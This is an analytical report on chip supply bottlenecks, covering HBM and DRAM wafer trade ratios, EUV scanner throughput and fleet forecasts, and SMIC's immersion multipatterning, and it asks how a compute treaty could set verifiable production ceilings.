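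There is less evidence on bonding. In September 2025, Micron said it expected its investments in HBM assembly and test to position it well for 2026 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). This suggests that bonders and testers would not limit its HBM output that year. Micron is still building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, which should add capacity from the first half of 2027, so its existing lines will not be enough for later volumes.

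*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of SK Hynix's October 2026 earnings call, reports that some customers want to move from twelve-high to eight-high stacks. Twenty-four DRAM dies make two twelve-high stacks or three eight-high ones, so a chip designer can build more processors from the same DRAM wafers, with less memory on each. SK Hynix told analysts that eight-high stacks need more base dies and more assembly and test work per bit, and that its production plans allow for this. Customers would have gained nothing from the change if testers or base dies had been the tightest constraint, so their requests suggest that neither was. The requests reveal little about bonders, since each DRAM die needs one bond whatever the height of the stack.

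Lithography may matter more later. Memory makers accounted for 51% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*), and Micron has signed a multi-year agreement for EUV scanners. These purchases show that memory makers expect to need scanners for their next processes. But a company short of floor space today would also order scanners for a fab it plans to open in 2028, so the purchases don't show that scanners are limiting production now.

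If floor space is the constraint, a treaty could have states declare the floor area of their memory fabs as well as the machines inside, and inspectors could check the area by measuring it. New fabs take years to build. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and expects the site to add supply in 2030 or later. Its second Idaho fab was due to start construction in 2026 and open at the end of 2028. Existing buildings can add supply sooner. Micron expects a fab it recently bought in Taiwan to ship meaningful volumes by mid-2027, and the industry is converting cleanrooms from flash storage (NAND) to DRAM. States would have to declare the area of those buildings too.

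### Ordinary DRAM lines as a reserve

HBM needs more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. Vias and a much wider connection with the processor take up part of each HBM die, leaving less room for memory cells, and some finished dies are lost when a stack fails. The industry calls the ratio of wafers needed the trade ratio. In December 2025, Micron put it at 3 to 1 against DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. By June 2026, a Micron executive was describing it as more than 3 to 1 and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026).

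The often-quoted upper figure of four has weaker support. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a thread on the SemiWiki forum, user nl relays a range of 3:1 to 4:1 from an article by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Four is plausible for newer HBM, given the trend Micron describes, but its statements support only "more than three".

With the ratio, an inspector can turn DRAM wafers into AI chips:

chips = W × B / (R × M)

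Here W is the number of DRAM wafers a month, B is the memory on an ordinary DRAM wafer, R is the trade ratio and M is the memory on each AI chip. Suppose a state starts 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and has enough via etchers and stack bonders to turn 20,000 of them into HBM. An ordinary wafer holds 3,000 GB of working memory, and each AI chip carries 288 GB, as the B300 does. These figures are all assumptions except the B300's memory.

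| Tools counted | DRAM wafers for HBM | Chips a month at 3:1 | Chips a month at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM-only tools | 20,000 | 69,000 | 52,000 |
| All DRAM tools | 100,000 | 347,000 | 260,000 |

The ceiling changes fivefold depending on which tools are counted, and by a quarter depending on which of the disputed ratios is used. The lower ratio is the safer assumption for a treaty because it gives the higher ceiling. A state could also get more memory from each wafer by going back to an older generation of HBM with a lower ratio.

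The 80,000 wafers in between are a reserve that the state in the example could convert to HBM. To convert them all, it would need five times as many via etchers and stack bonders, and space for them. It would also have to give up 240 million GB of ordinary DRAM a month in exchange for 80 million GB of HBM.

Commercial makers currently have a reason not to use much of this reserve. According to 聯合新聞網, Micron expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the gap in profit margin between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM is more profitable. The contract price of one common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the HBM shortage therefore comes from business decisions about how to use wafers, and a government that wanted AI chips more than profits could reverse those decisions.

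How quickly a state could add HBM capacity depends on the extra tools. If stack bonders and via etchers take about as long to arrive as CoWoS equipment, seven to nine months, a state could order and install them between two yearly declarations. Makers that already run HBM lines know how to set up the tools, so the delay would come mostly from deliveries and floor space. A count of HBM-only tools could then be badly out of date within a year.

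The DRAM total grows more slowly. Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in 2026, and SK Hynix expects growth of about 25% in 2027, while CoWoS capacity has been growing several times as fast. Some DRAM growth requires no extra wafers, because a finer process puts more memory on each one. Micron expected its newest process to be the main source of its own DRAM growth in 2026. A ceiling based on DRAM machines would therefore need an updated figure for B every year, even if no new machines had arrived.

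### AI chips without HBM

A state could also avoid HBM by building AI processors with other memory. Graphics cards use GDDR, and phones use LPDDR, a low-power type that Micron and SK Hynix now also sell for AI servers. Both are kinds of DRAM that don't need HBM's tall stacks or interposer.

The cost is mostly in bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its memory. To write one word or word fragment (a token), a simple language model has to read all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For a single user, its speed therefore has an upper limit:

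tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

Nvidia's published specifications give the H100 about 3.35 TB a second of HBM bandwidth and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, about 1 TB a second of GDDR bandwidth. A model with 70 GB of weights could produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user on the H100. It would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB, but split across several of those cards working in turn, it would produce about 14. Serving many users at once narrows the gap because one read of the weights can serve all of them, but each gaming card still holds far less memory, and the cards lose time passing data to one another.

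Designers already accept some loss of this kind when HBM is scarce. Nvidia lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4 to ease supply, according to press reports cited by 董. A state that cared more about the number of processors than about the speed of each could accept a much greater loss.

A state would also get more memory from its wafers by making ordinary DRAM, because the trade ratio does not apply to it. The 100,000 wafers in the example would hold enough ordinary DRAM for about 1.04 million processors with 288 GB each, three times the highest HBM figure in the table. A treaty that defined AI chips by their HBM would not count any of these processors. A count of all DRAM tools would still cover them, but an inspector would have to leave the ratio out of the calculation and accept an upper limit three times as high.

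Some processors don't use DRAM as their main memory. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with about 44 GB of memory on the processor itself. This memory is fast, but its capacity is very small for so much silicon, so a large model needs many such wafers. The same logic fabs make the memory and the processor, so a state that took this route would need no HBM or DRAM tools but many more hours on its logic scanners.

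## EUV scanners and the forecast for 2028 to 2030

In 2024 and 2025, AI chip production had far more room to grow in logic than in memory or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in those years. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. An upper limit on AI logic production calculated from the number of EUV scanners would therefore have been roughly nine times what TSMC made for the four companies.

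Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this slack to disappear. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he forecasts that EUV scanners will be the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. If he is right, the machines that are easiest to count will also be the ones that most limit output. His forecast starts from an estimate of how many scanners it takes to make the chips for one large data centre.

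### Three and a half scanners for a gigawatt

Companies often describe AI data centres by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Patel estimates the wafers needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Most of the logic uses TSMC's 3 nm process and a little uses the older 5 nm process. (Both are names for generations of manufacturing, not measurements.)

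| Wafers | Number for one gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | about 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | not stated | 0.9 million with DRAM |
| DRAM | 170,000 | not stated | 0.9 million with 5 nm logic |

A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of which use EUV. The 0.9 million passes for the other wafers imply about five EUV passes on each DRAM wafer. Memory would then account for roughly 40% of EUV work.

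Patel assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. With 8,760 hours in a year, the number of scanners is

2,000,000 / (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) = 2,000,000 / 591,300 ≈ 3.4

which he rounds to three and a half. These scanners would have to work for a whole year. A state that wanted the same chips in a month would need about 40.

Inspectors who count only the EUV scanners in logic fabs should divide that count by about two scanners per gigawatt instead of 3.4, because the DRAM passes happen in other fabs. A memory maker that printed its DRAM with immersion scanners would also reduce the number of EUV scanners needed per gigawatt.

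Patel estimates that the three and a half scanners needed for a gigawatt of data centre capacity cost $1.2 billion, out of a total of about $50 billion. A buyer short of scanners could pay several times the current price without raising the total much, so a lack of money is unlikely to limit the number of scanners.

These figures are estimates given in an interview by a man who sells supply-chain data. He did not explain there how he arrived at the wafer counts or at 75 wafers an hour, so an outsider can check the arithmetic but not most of the inputs.

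### Whether 75 wafers an hour is realistic

ASML's own rating is about three times as high. In April 2026, ASML (2026) said it had raised the speed of its NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260 around 2028, and the company expects 330 by 2031. van Gerven, writing in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, gives 160 for the older NXE:3600D. With 2 million passes and 90% uptime, the rated speeds give these results:

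| Scanner | Wafers an hour | Scanners per gigawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's assumption | 75 | 3.4 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 1.6 |
| NXE:3800E | 230 | 1.1 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 1.0 |
| Target for 2031 | 330 | 0.8 |

A fleet of 300 scanners would support about 89 gigawatts of chips a year at Patel's rate and 272 at the NXE:3800E's rated speed. The choice of rate therefore changes a treaty ceiling by a factor of three.

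Part of the gap comes from the dose of light. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the product page, gives the rating for a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The time for one wafer is roughly

time = handling time + dose × exposed area / light power

If handling took no time, an NXE:3600D would slow to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of 64, and an NXE:3800E at a dose of 92. Handling does take time, so the real doses would have to be higher. Dose alone could plausibly explain the lower rate on the NXE:3600D, but on the NXE:3800E the dose would have to be more than three times the rated value.

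Actual output in fabs fits Patel's number better. He assumes that a scanner exposes 591,300 wafers a year, and in 2022, 51 EUV scanners each exposed more than 500,000. Scanners lose time to repairs and waiting for wafers as well as to high doses, and many in the world's fleet are old. But a state trying to break a limit could beat the average. The best machine that year kept up more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week. At that pace, the requirement would fall to about 1.9 scanners per gigawatt.

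Uptime matters much less. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported an average of about 75% around 2019, and 85% for customers who put off updates. Even an uptime of 75% would raise Patel's figure only from 3.4 to 4.1.

A rate of 75 wafers an hour is reasonable for forecasting what the industry will make, but a treaty ceiling should use each scanner model's rated speed.

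### How the slack in logic shrinks

The factor of nine from Epoch AI's estimate is one divided by 11%. It is only a rough guide to spare scanner time because it is based on wafer counts, though wafers differ in how many EUV passes they need, and because it leaves out the EUV work on memory.

Epoch AI adds that leading-edge logic fabs were busy throughout. The slack consisted of other companies' products, and AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding those companies, without waiting for a new fab. As they do so, the gap between the scanner count and AI output closes:

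| AI share of capacity | Capacity divided by AI use |
|---|---|
| 11% | 9.1 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.4 |

AI's share should rise fastest on TSMC's 3 nm process. Epoch AI expects Rubin's move to 3 nm to give AI a larger share of advanced capacity. According to Patel, Apple took the vast majority of 3 nm wafers in 2025 but is moving to 2 nm, which frees room for AI chips. His interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia alone would have about 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027. That would leave a slack of 1.4 on 3 nm, about as little as packaging had in 2025.

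A capacity shortage at one process does not mean that EUV scanners are scarce overall, though. TSMC also uses EUV at 2 nm and 5 nm, and memory makers use it for DRAM. In July 2026, ASML (2026) reported that chipmakers were adding a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm for AI and expanding 2 nm as fast as they could. A government that controlled these fabs could also use the 2 nm lines for AI once its chip designers had adapted their designs to that process.

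Patel expects American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. By a rough estimate from his numbers, filling all of that with Rubin chips would take the output of 70 scanners for a year, about a quarter of the 250 to 300 he thinks exist worldwide. The true share is uncertain, because many of the chips being installed are older designs and other countries are building data centres too. Still, even on the estimate that supports his warning, EUV scanners did not limit AI chips in 2026.

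TSMC's decisions about which chips to make also affect the share. Patel says TSMC prefers to give 3 nm wafers to Amazon's server processors over Amazon's AI chips, because it sees ordinary processors as steadier business.

### Why the shortage would reach scanners last

The main limit on AI computing has moved several times, and Patel argues that it moves towards whatever takes longest to expand. When packaging ran short, TSMC could add lines within months. Power and data centres were the next limits, and he considers both far simpler to build than chips. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years.

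| Period | Main limit on Patel's account | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| to about 2024 | packaging | seven to nine months for machines |
| 2025 | power and data centres | under a year |
| 2026–27 | logic and memory | two to three years for a fab |
| from 2028 or 2029 | EUV scanners | limited by ASML's own suppliers |

This sequence describes computing power in use, so it includes limits that a count of chipmaking tools wouldn't show. A shortage of electricity leaves chips unused but doesn't stop a fab from making more. That is why Patel can name power as the main limit in 2025 while Epoch AI names memory.

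Until recently, chipmakers could also meet AI demand by shifting capacity from phones and PCs. Patel thinks that spare capacity is nearly used up, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. If so, more output would require new fabs, which need new scanners. But Epoch AI's 11% figure suggests that plenty of logic capacity was still making other things at the end of 2025. Chipmakers may have little left to shift because phone makers will pay to keep their share, while a government willing to do without new phones may still be able to redirect a lot.

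When scanners take over as the limit depends on how quickly the other steps catch up. Suppose scanner capacity starts at *S* times what AI needs and packaging at 1.2 times, the margin from 2025. If scanner capacity grows 25% a year and packaging grows by a yearly rate *g*, the two ceilings meet after

years = ln(S / 1.2) / ln((1 + g) / 1.25)

| Growth in packaging | Years if S = 9 (from Epoch AI's wafer share) | Years if S = 4 (from Patel's figures) |
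|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 80% a year | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 100% a year | 4.3 | 2.6 |

If packaging grows by 80% or more every year, scanners become the lower ceiling around 2029 starting from a slack of four in 2026, or around 2030 starting from a slack of nine in 2025. The first date is close to Patel's. If packaging grows by only 50% a year, the change comes well into the 2030s from either starting point. All of these dates assume that AI can have every scanner. If makers of other products kept half the scanner time, a slack of four would fall to two, and the ceilings would meet within a year and a half at the faster growth rates.

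Memory could stay scarcer than either, because SK Hynix expects the industry's DRAM output to grow only about as fast as the scanner fleet. Patel forecasts that the scanners of 2030 could support 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, that would take about 2.8 million wafers a month. Patel notes that no company yet makes a million wafers a month on any one process, though he thinks the memory makers may get there. Three of them would each have to reach that rate and use nearly all of the output for AI.

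The same arithmetic for logic gives 917,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, about six times the 150,000 that his interviewer gave offhand for current capacity. The 200 gigawatts is therefore an upper limit, and reaching it would require a matching increase in every other kind of tool in the fab.

### ASML's output and the size of the fleet

Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV scanners in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even if its suppliers expanded aggressively. Those machines would bring the existing fleet of 250 to 300 to about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that gives his figure of 200 gigawatts.

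He compared that with what AI companies want. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, and Patel assumes that Anthropic and Google will each need about the same. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together that comes to 256 gigawatts a year, which would leave no capacity for phone chips. These are ambitions, not paid orders.

EUV scanners are hard to make in larger numbers because their main parts come from specialists with long supply chains. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, which hits each droplet of molten tin with a laser three times so that it gives off EUV light. The German company Zeiss makes the optics. Each scanner needs about 18 mirrors with almost perfect coatings, Patel says, so 60 scanners a year require more than a thousand. He estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and he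 doubts that anyone could quickly train many more. He also blames cautious suppliers, who remember earlier slumps and plan for less than their customers ask for. Each company further up the chain trims the forecast again.

ASML has raised its plans since the interview:

| Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | not stated |
| ASML, April | at least 60 | at least 80 | not stated |
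| ASML, July | about 65 | 30% more | another 30% under study |
| ASML, October | unchanged | unchanged | more than 30% under study |

In July, ASML (2026) gave the increases only as percentages. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts them to an output of 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If ASML reaches 110 in 2028, it will meet Patel's forecast for 2030 two years early.

If ASML made 110 scanners a year from 2028 to 2030, the fleet would reach 730 to 780, at most about a tenth more than Patel's 700. Even a large error in yearly output would change the total only modestly, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will have been made before 2028.

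ASML has also changed its position on whether it can meet demand. In a July interview, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, pointed to the company's "ability to respond to that demand", and ASML said it had already received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. In October, ASML (2026) acknowledged that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

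That is the best support so far for Patel's view, and it came from the company best placed to know, but it does not show that scanners limit AI chips in particular. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), memory makers bought 46% of ASML's systems by value in the third quarter. Buyers who expect a shortage also have reason to order early.

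ASML cannot quickly raise output if its production plan turns out too low. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML's advanced tools take more than a year from order to delivery, and that the first phase of its new Dutch campus is not due until 2029. Until then, the company is trying to build each machine faster in its existing space.

The EUV fleet grows slowly enough to make a scanner count useful for a treaty. Adding 65 machines to a fleet of 250 to 300 would increase it by 22–26% in a year, while forecasts for packaging growth range from about 50% to more than 100%. A yearly declaration of scanners would therefore go out of date much more slowly than one of packaging. Inspectors could also ask ASML for its order book and see most of the next year's additions before they were built.

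Capacity grows faster than the number of machines, though, because new machines process more wafers an hour. If the existing 275 or so are rated at 160 wafers an hour on average and the 65 new ones at 230, the fleet grows by 24% in number and 34% in rated output. Upgrades to existing machines add further capacity. ASML describes many of them as mainly software, with little interruption to the machine, and strong demand raised its revenue from service and upgrades from €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third.

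ASML's newest EUV scanners, the high-NA type, use larger optics to print finer patterns. According to ASML, chipmakers have reported that one high-NA exposure can replace three ordinary EUV exposures. Intel already uses the machines in production, and Jacob reports that Samsung and TSMC plan to begin mass production with them by 2028. ASML's targets of 65, 85 and 110 cover only the ordinary, low-NA scanners, so high-NA machines would add to those totals. A declaration would need to list the two types separately, because on some layers one high-NA scanner could do the work of several low-NA scanners.

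Inspectors also may not be able to count on ASML being the only source of EUV scanners for the whole period. Patel expects China to have working EUV scanners of its own by 2030, though not to make many. He notes that ASML needed five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. A few Chinese scanners would barely change the world total, but they would not appear in ASML's sales records, so checking a state's declaration against those records would no longer be enough.

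### Going back to 7 nm

Patel's interviewer raised the possibility of getting around a shortage of EUV scanners by making AI chips on the older 7 nm process. Fabs can print 7 nm chips with immersion scanners alone, and TSMC still has a great deal of 7 nm capacity. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, while the B100, made on a 4 nm process, performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip. The interviewer guessed that a 7 nm wafer might provide half as much computing as a newer one, and that the old fabs could add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

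Patel accepts that this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but he thinks the loss would be much greater than half. Large models run across many chips at once. He gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which served its model from groups of 160 processors. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip holds less computing power, so data for the same job has to cross these slow links more often.

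His main evidence is a comparison of two generations of Nvidia chips running DeepSeek's model and another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. When each had to produce 100 tokens a second, Blackwell outperformed the older Hopper by about 20 times, although it was only two or three times better in raw operations.

But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing process, as Patel says, so the 20-fold gap comes from networking, memory and design rather than finer transistors. That helps the interviewer's case as much as Patel's, since a new 7 nm chip could use some of the same improvements. Patel replies that only some of them would carry over, and that Rubin's design depends partly on what 3 nm allows. He gives no figure comparing a modern 7 nm design with a modern 3 nm one, which would settle the question.

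Putting several dies in one package partly helps by shortening the distance between them, as Huawei has done with its Ascend processors. Patel objects that this also works on 3 nm chips, so it doesn't close the gap between the two processes. That is a strong objection for a company competing with others that use 3 nm, but a state trying to exceed a treaty limit only needs more computing power than it declared, which worse chips can still provide.

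Gigawatts are also a poor unit for this comparison, because a gigawatt of 7 nm chips does much less computing than a gigawatt of Rubin chips. An extra 50 gigawatts from old fabs would therefore add far less than a quarter to the computing power of the 200 gigawatts that Patel expects EUV scanners to allow. A treaty that capped the number of AI chips would also miss this difference, since it would count old and new chips equally.

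This route needs immersion scanners, which are also more numerous than EUV scanners. ASML planned to make about 130 of them in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, twice its EUV output in each year. Patel thinks China could be making on the order of 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030.

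## Making 7 nm chips without EUV at SMIC

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 without owning an EUV scanner. It prints the finest layers with immersion scanners and multipatterning, which builds one layer through several exposures, or through one exposure and extra deposition and etch steps. Chinese firms own enough immersion scanners to make, in theory, several times more 7 nm wafers than any published estimate of SMIC's capacity. SMIC therefore seems to be limited by something other than scanners, most likely etch, deposition and measuring tools. This is the best argument for declaring etch and deposition tools, although they are much harder to count than scanners.

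### Printing lines that are too fine for the scanner

The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how close together it can print lines. The smallest spacing, from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, is roughly

spacing = 2 × k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k*, which describes how well the fab runs the process, can't fall below 0.25. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so the tightest pattern it can print in one exposure repeats every 71 nm, and fabs usually stay near 80 nm. The limit for an ordinary EUV scanner is about 20 nm, or around 30 nm in practice. TSMC's 7 nm process repeats its tightest wires about every 40 nm and its fins, the upright silicon ridges that form the transistors, about every 30 nm, so an immersion scanner can't print either in one exposure.

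One solution is to expose and etch repeatedly. The fab splits the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. The scanner prints the first mask, and an etcher cuts its lines into a thin, hard film. The fab then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and repeats these steps with the second mask, cutting its lines into the gaps in the same film. A last etch copies the combined pattern into the layer below. Using three or four masks gives even finer lines. The scanner has to align each pattern with the previous one to within a few nanometres, because an error makes one gap too wide and the next too narrow.

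The other solution, spacer patterning, gets two lines from each printed line:

1. The scanner prints lines about 80 nm apart, and an etcher cuts them into a temporary film. The ridges that remain are the core.
2. A deposition tool coats everything, including the sides of the ridges, with a thin, even film.
3. An etcher cuts straight down and clears the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them. The film on the sides survives because it is as tall as the ridge.
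4. Another etch removes the core. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, the spacers, so the lines now repeat every 40 nm.
5. The scanner makes one or more further exposures to mark where lines should end, and an etcher cuts them there. These cuts are necessary because the spacers form closed loops around each ridge.
6. An etcher copies the finished pattern into the layer below.

To quadruple the lines, the fab copies the first spacers into a second temporary film and repeats steps 2 to 4 on the new ridges. Lines printed 120 nm apart then give fins every 30 nm.

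The methods use different amounts of each tool. These are simplified counts for one layer, and real recipes add more coatings and cleaning:

| Method | Scanner exposures | Film depositions | Etch steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two immersion exposures | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Spacer doubling, one cut | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Four immersion exposures | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spacer quadrupling, two cuts | 3 | 4 | 9 |

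Spacer doubling with one cut saves no scanner time. Fabs use it mainly because both spacers come from the same exposure and so have no alignment error between them. Quadrupling does save scanner time, but it requires a lot of etching and deposition.

Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, each with 12 layers that need four times the density that a single exposure can print. A scanner handles 275 wafers an hour, an etch or deposition chamber handles 20 (a guess), and both run 80% of the time. With four exposures per layer, the fab needs about 15 scanners and 310 chambers. With spacer quadrupling, it needs about 11 scanners and 680 chambers. A fab that is short of scanners can therefore make more wafers by switching to spacer quadrupling and buying more chambers, so a treaty ceiling based on scanners has to assume the method with the fewest exposures.

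American Affairs, a policy journal, makes the same point about Chinese fabs: multipatterning with older scanners also takes advanced deposition and etch tools.

### How many wafers the scanners would allow

In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, estimated what China's recent scanner purchases could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of sales, so SMIC and its peers probably received close to 90, worth $5–7 billion. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a US House committee, gives the same number and adds that China bought only 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

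AEI puts each scanner's theoretical maximum at 2.4 million passes a year, based on running nonstop all year at 275 wafers an hour. It counts more than 80 lithography steps on a 7 nm wafer, about a dozen of which need doubling or quadrupling on an immersion scanner. It uses these figures to estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, and that the 90 machines could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafer starts.

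AEI does not give the number of passes per wafer, but its estimate can be roughly reconstructed. Doubling or quadrupling 12 layers adds 12 to 36 passes. On top of 80 steps, that is an increase of only 15–45%, below AEI's factor of 1.5 to 2. The figures fit better if older dry scanners, which work without the film of water, do most of the coarse steps. If immersion scanners would otherwise do 30 steps, multipatterning raises that to 42 to 66. The 90 scanners can make 216 million passes a year, enough for 3.3 to 5.1 million wafers, or about 270,000 to 430,000 a month.

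Even if immersion scanners did all 80 steps and the extra ones, the scanners bought in one year could process 155,000 wafers a month. AEI puts China's whole fleet at several hundred.

The paper argues that the United States and its allies should tighten export controls by regulating scanners according to what they can do, presuming against any sale of advanced ones to China, and stopping ASML from servicing those already there. A high estimate of Chinese capacity helps that case. SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity, and most of the other estimates of its capacity and tools also come from American analysts who favour stricter controls.

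Outside estimates of that capacity vary. Tom's Hardware reports figures from the newspaper Nikkei and the bank UBS in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. SemiAnalysis has published two estimates of its own, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and later in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
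| Nikkei | China, 7 nm and 5 nm class, early 2026 | under 20,000 |
| UBS | China, "advanced" fabs, 2025 | 30,000–50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, advanced processes, 2025 | nearly 50,000 |

Tom's Hardware reads the UBS figure as including 28 nm and 22 nm lines. If so, the 7 nm part is smaller. The two SemiAnalysis figures are not independent. Even so, the highest of these estimates is less than a fifth of what the 90 scanners would allow under AEI's assumptions.

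Some of the gap comes from the scanner speed AEI assumes. On Patel's figures, the world's EUV scanners process wafers at about a third of the hourly rate ASML lists for its recent models. If immersion scanners fell equally short of their rated speed, the 90 would allow 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, and the gap would shrink to a factor of two or three. Timing also contributes to the gap, because many scanners that arrived in 2024 could not have been making chips in volume by 2025.

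### Why SMIC makes fewer 7 nm wafers

Many of China's immersion scanners are used to make chips other than 7 nm ones. Some are at memory makers such as CXMT, which has a capacity of more than 250,000 DRAM wafers a month. SMIC also mostly makes older chips. *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives SMIC's total capacity as the equivalent of 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month. By area, that is about 490,000 of the 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use, so 7 nm takes up roughly a tenth of SMIC's capacity. SMIC's lines were running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company attributed the growth mainly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

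But older chips use few immersion passes. SMIC added 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2025, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. If each wafer needed 20 immersion passes, a generous guess for a 28 nm chip, this added capacity would occupy only five scanners at AEI's rate. Older chips and memory probably account for part of the gap, but they can't account for most of it unless the scanners also run far below their rated speed. For a treaty, scanners on these lines count as reserve capacity because a government could move them to 7 nm work.

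There is demand for SMIC's 7 nm wafers, but its capacity to make them is limited. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026), Liang and Li called this limit a more immediate problem for China's AI chips than design.

Yield is a large problem at SMIC, but it can't explain this gap directly, because AEI and the other analysts all count wafers started, whether or not the chips on them work. It matters for the number of chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 mm² work. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The usual formula is

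yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI's example implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which gives these yields:

| Die area | Working dies |
|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% |
| 400 mm² | 35% |
| 665 mm² | 18% |
| 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 used dies of about 665 mm², and its 2026 chip uses dies of about 400 mm². The 18% is close to the 20% that the think tank CSIS reported for SMIC's 7 nm AI chips, as quoted in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The match may be a coincidence, because the 18% depends on the 70%, which Epoch AI assumed.

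Low yield may still reduce the number of wafers indirectly. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave only a small share of its advanced capacity to AI chips in 2025 because small phone processors made better business sense. Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, expects low yields on 7 nm-class processes to hold back SMIC's profit margins throughout 2026. A commercial company would normally be slow to expand a line with low margins, but SMIC also has political reasons to expand. Better yield would also raise the number of chips without new machines. If the yield of the 665 mm² die rose from 18% to 54%, output would triple.

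The most direct evidence on tools comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners at its two most advanced fabs for 85,000 wafers a month of 14 nm and finer chips. They said the obstacle to making more 7 nm wafers was access to American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology (measuring the features on a wafer). SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month of 7 nm by the end of 2025, which would have used only part of the scanner capacity at those two fabs.

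SMIC's statements are consistent with this. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not yet have bought the supporting equipment, so the early purchases "may not be able to form production lines this year". He plausibly meant that SMIC had scanners but was still waiting for etchers, though he did not name either group of machines and other readings are possible.

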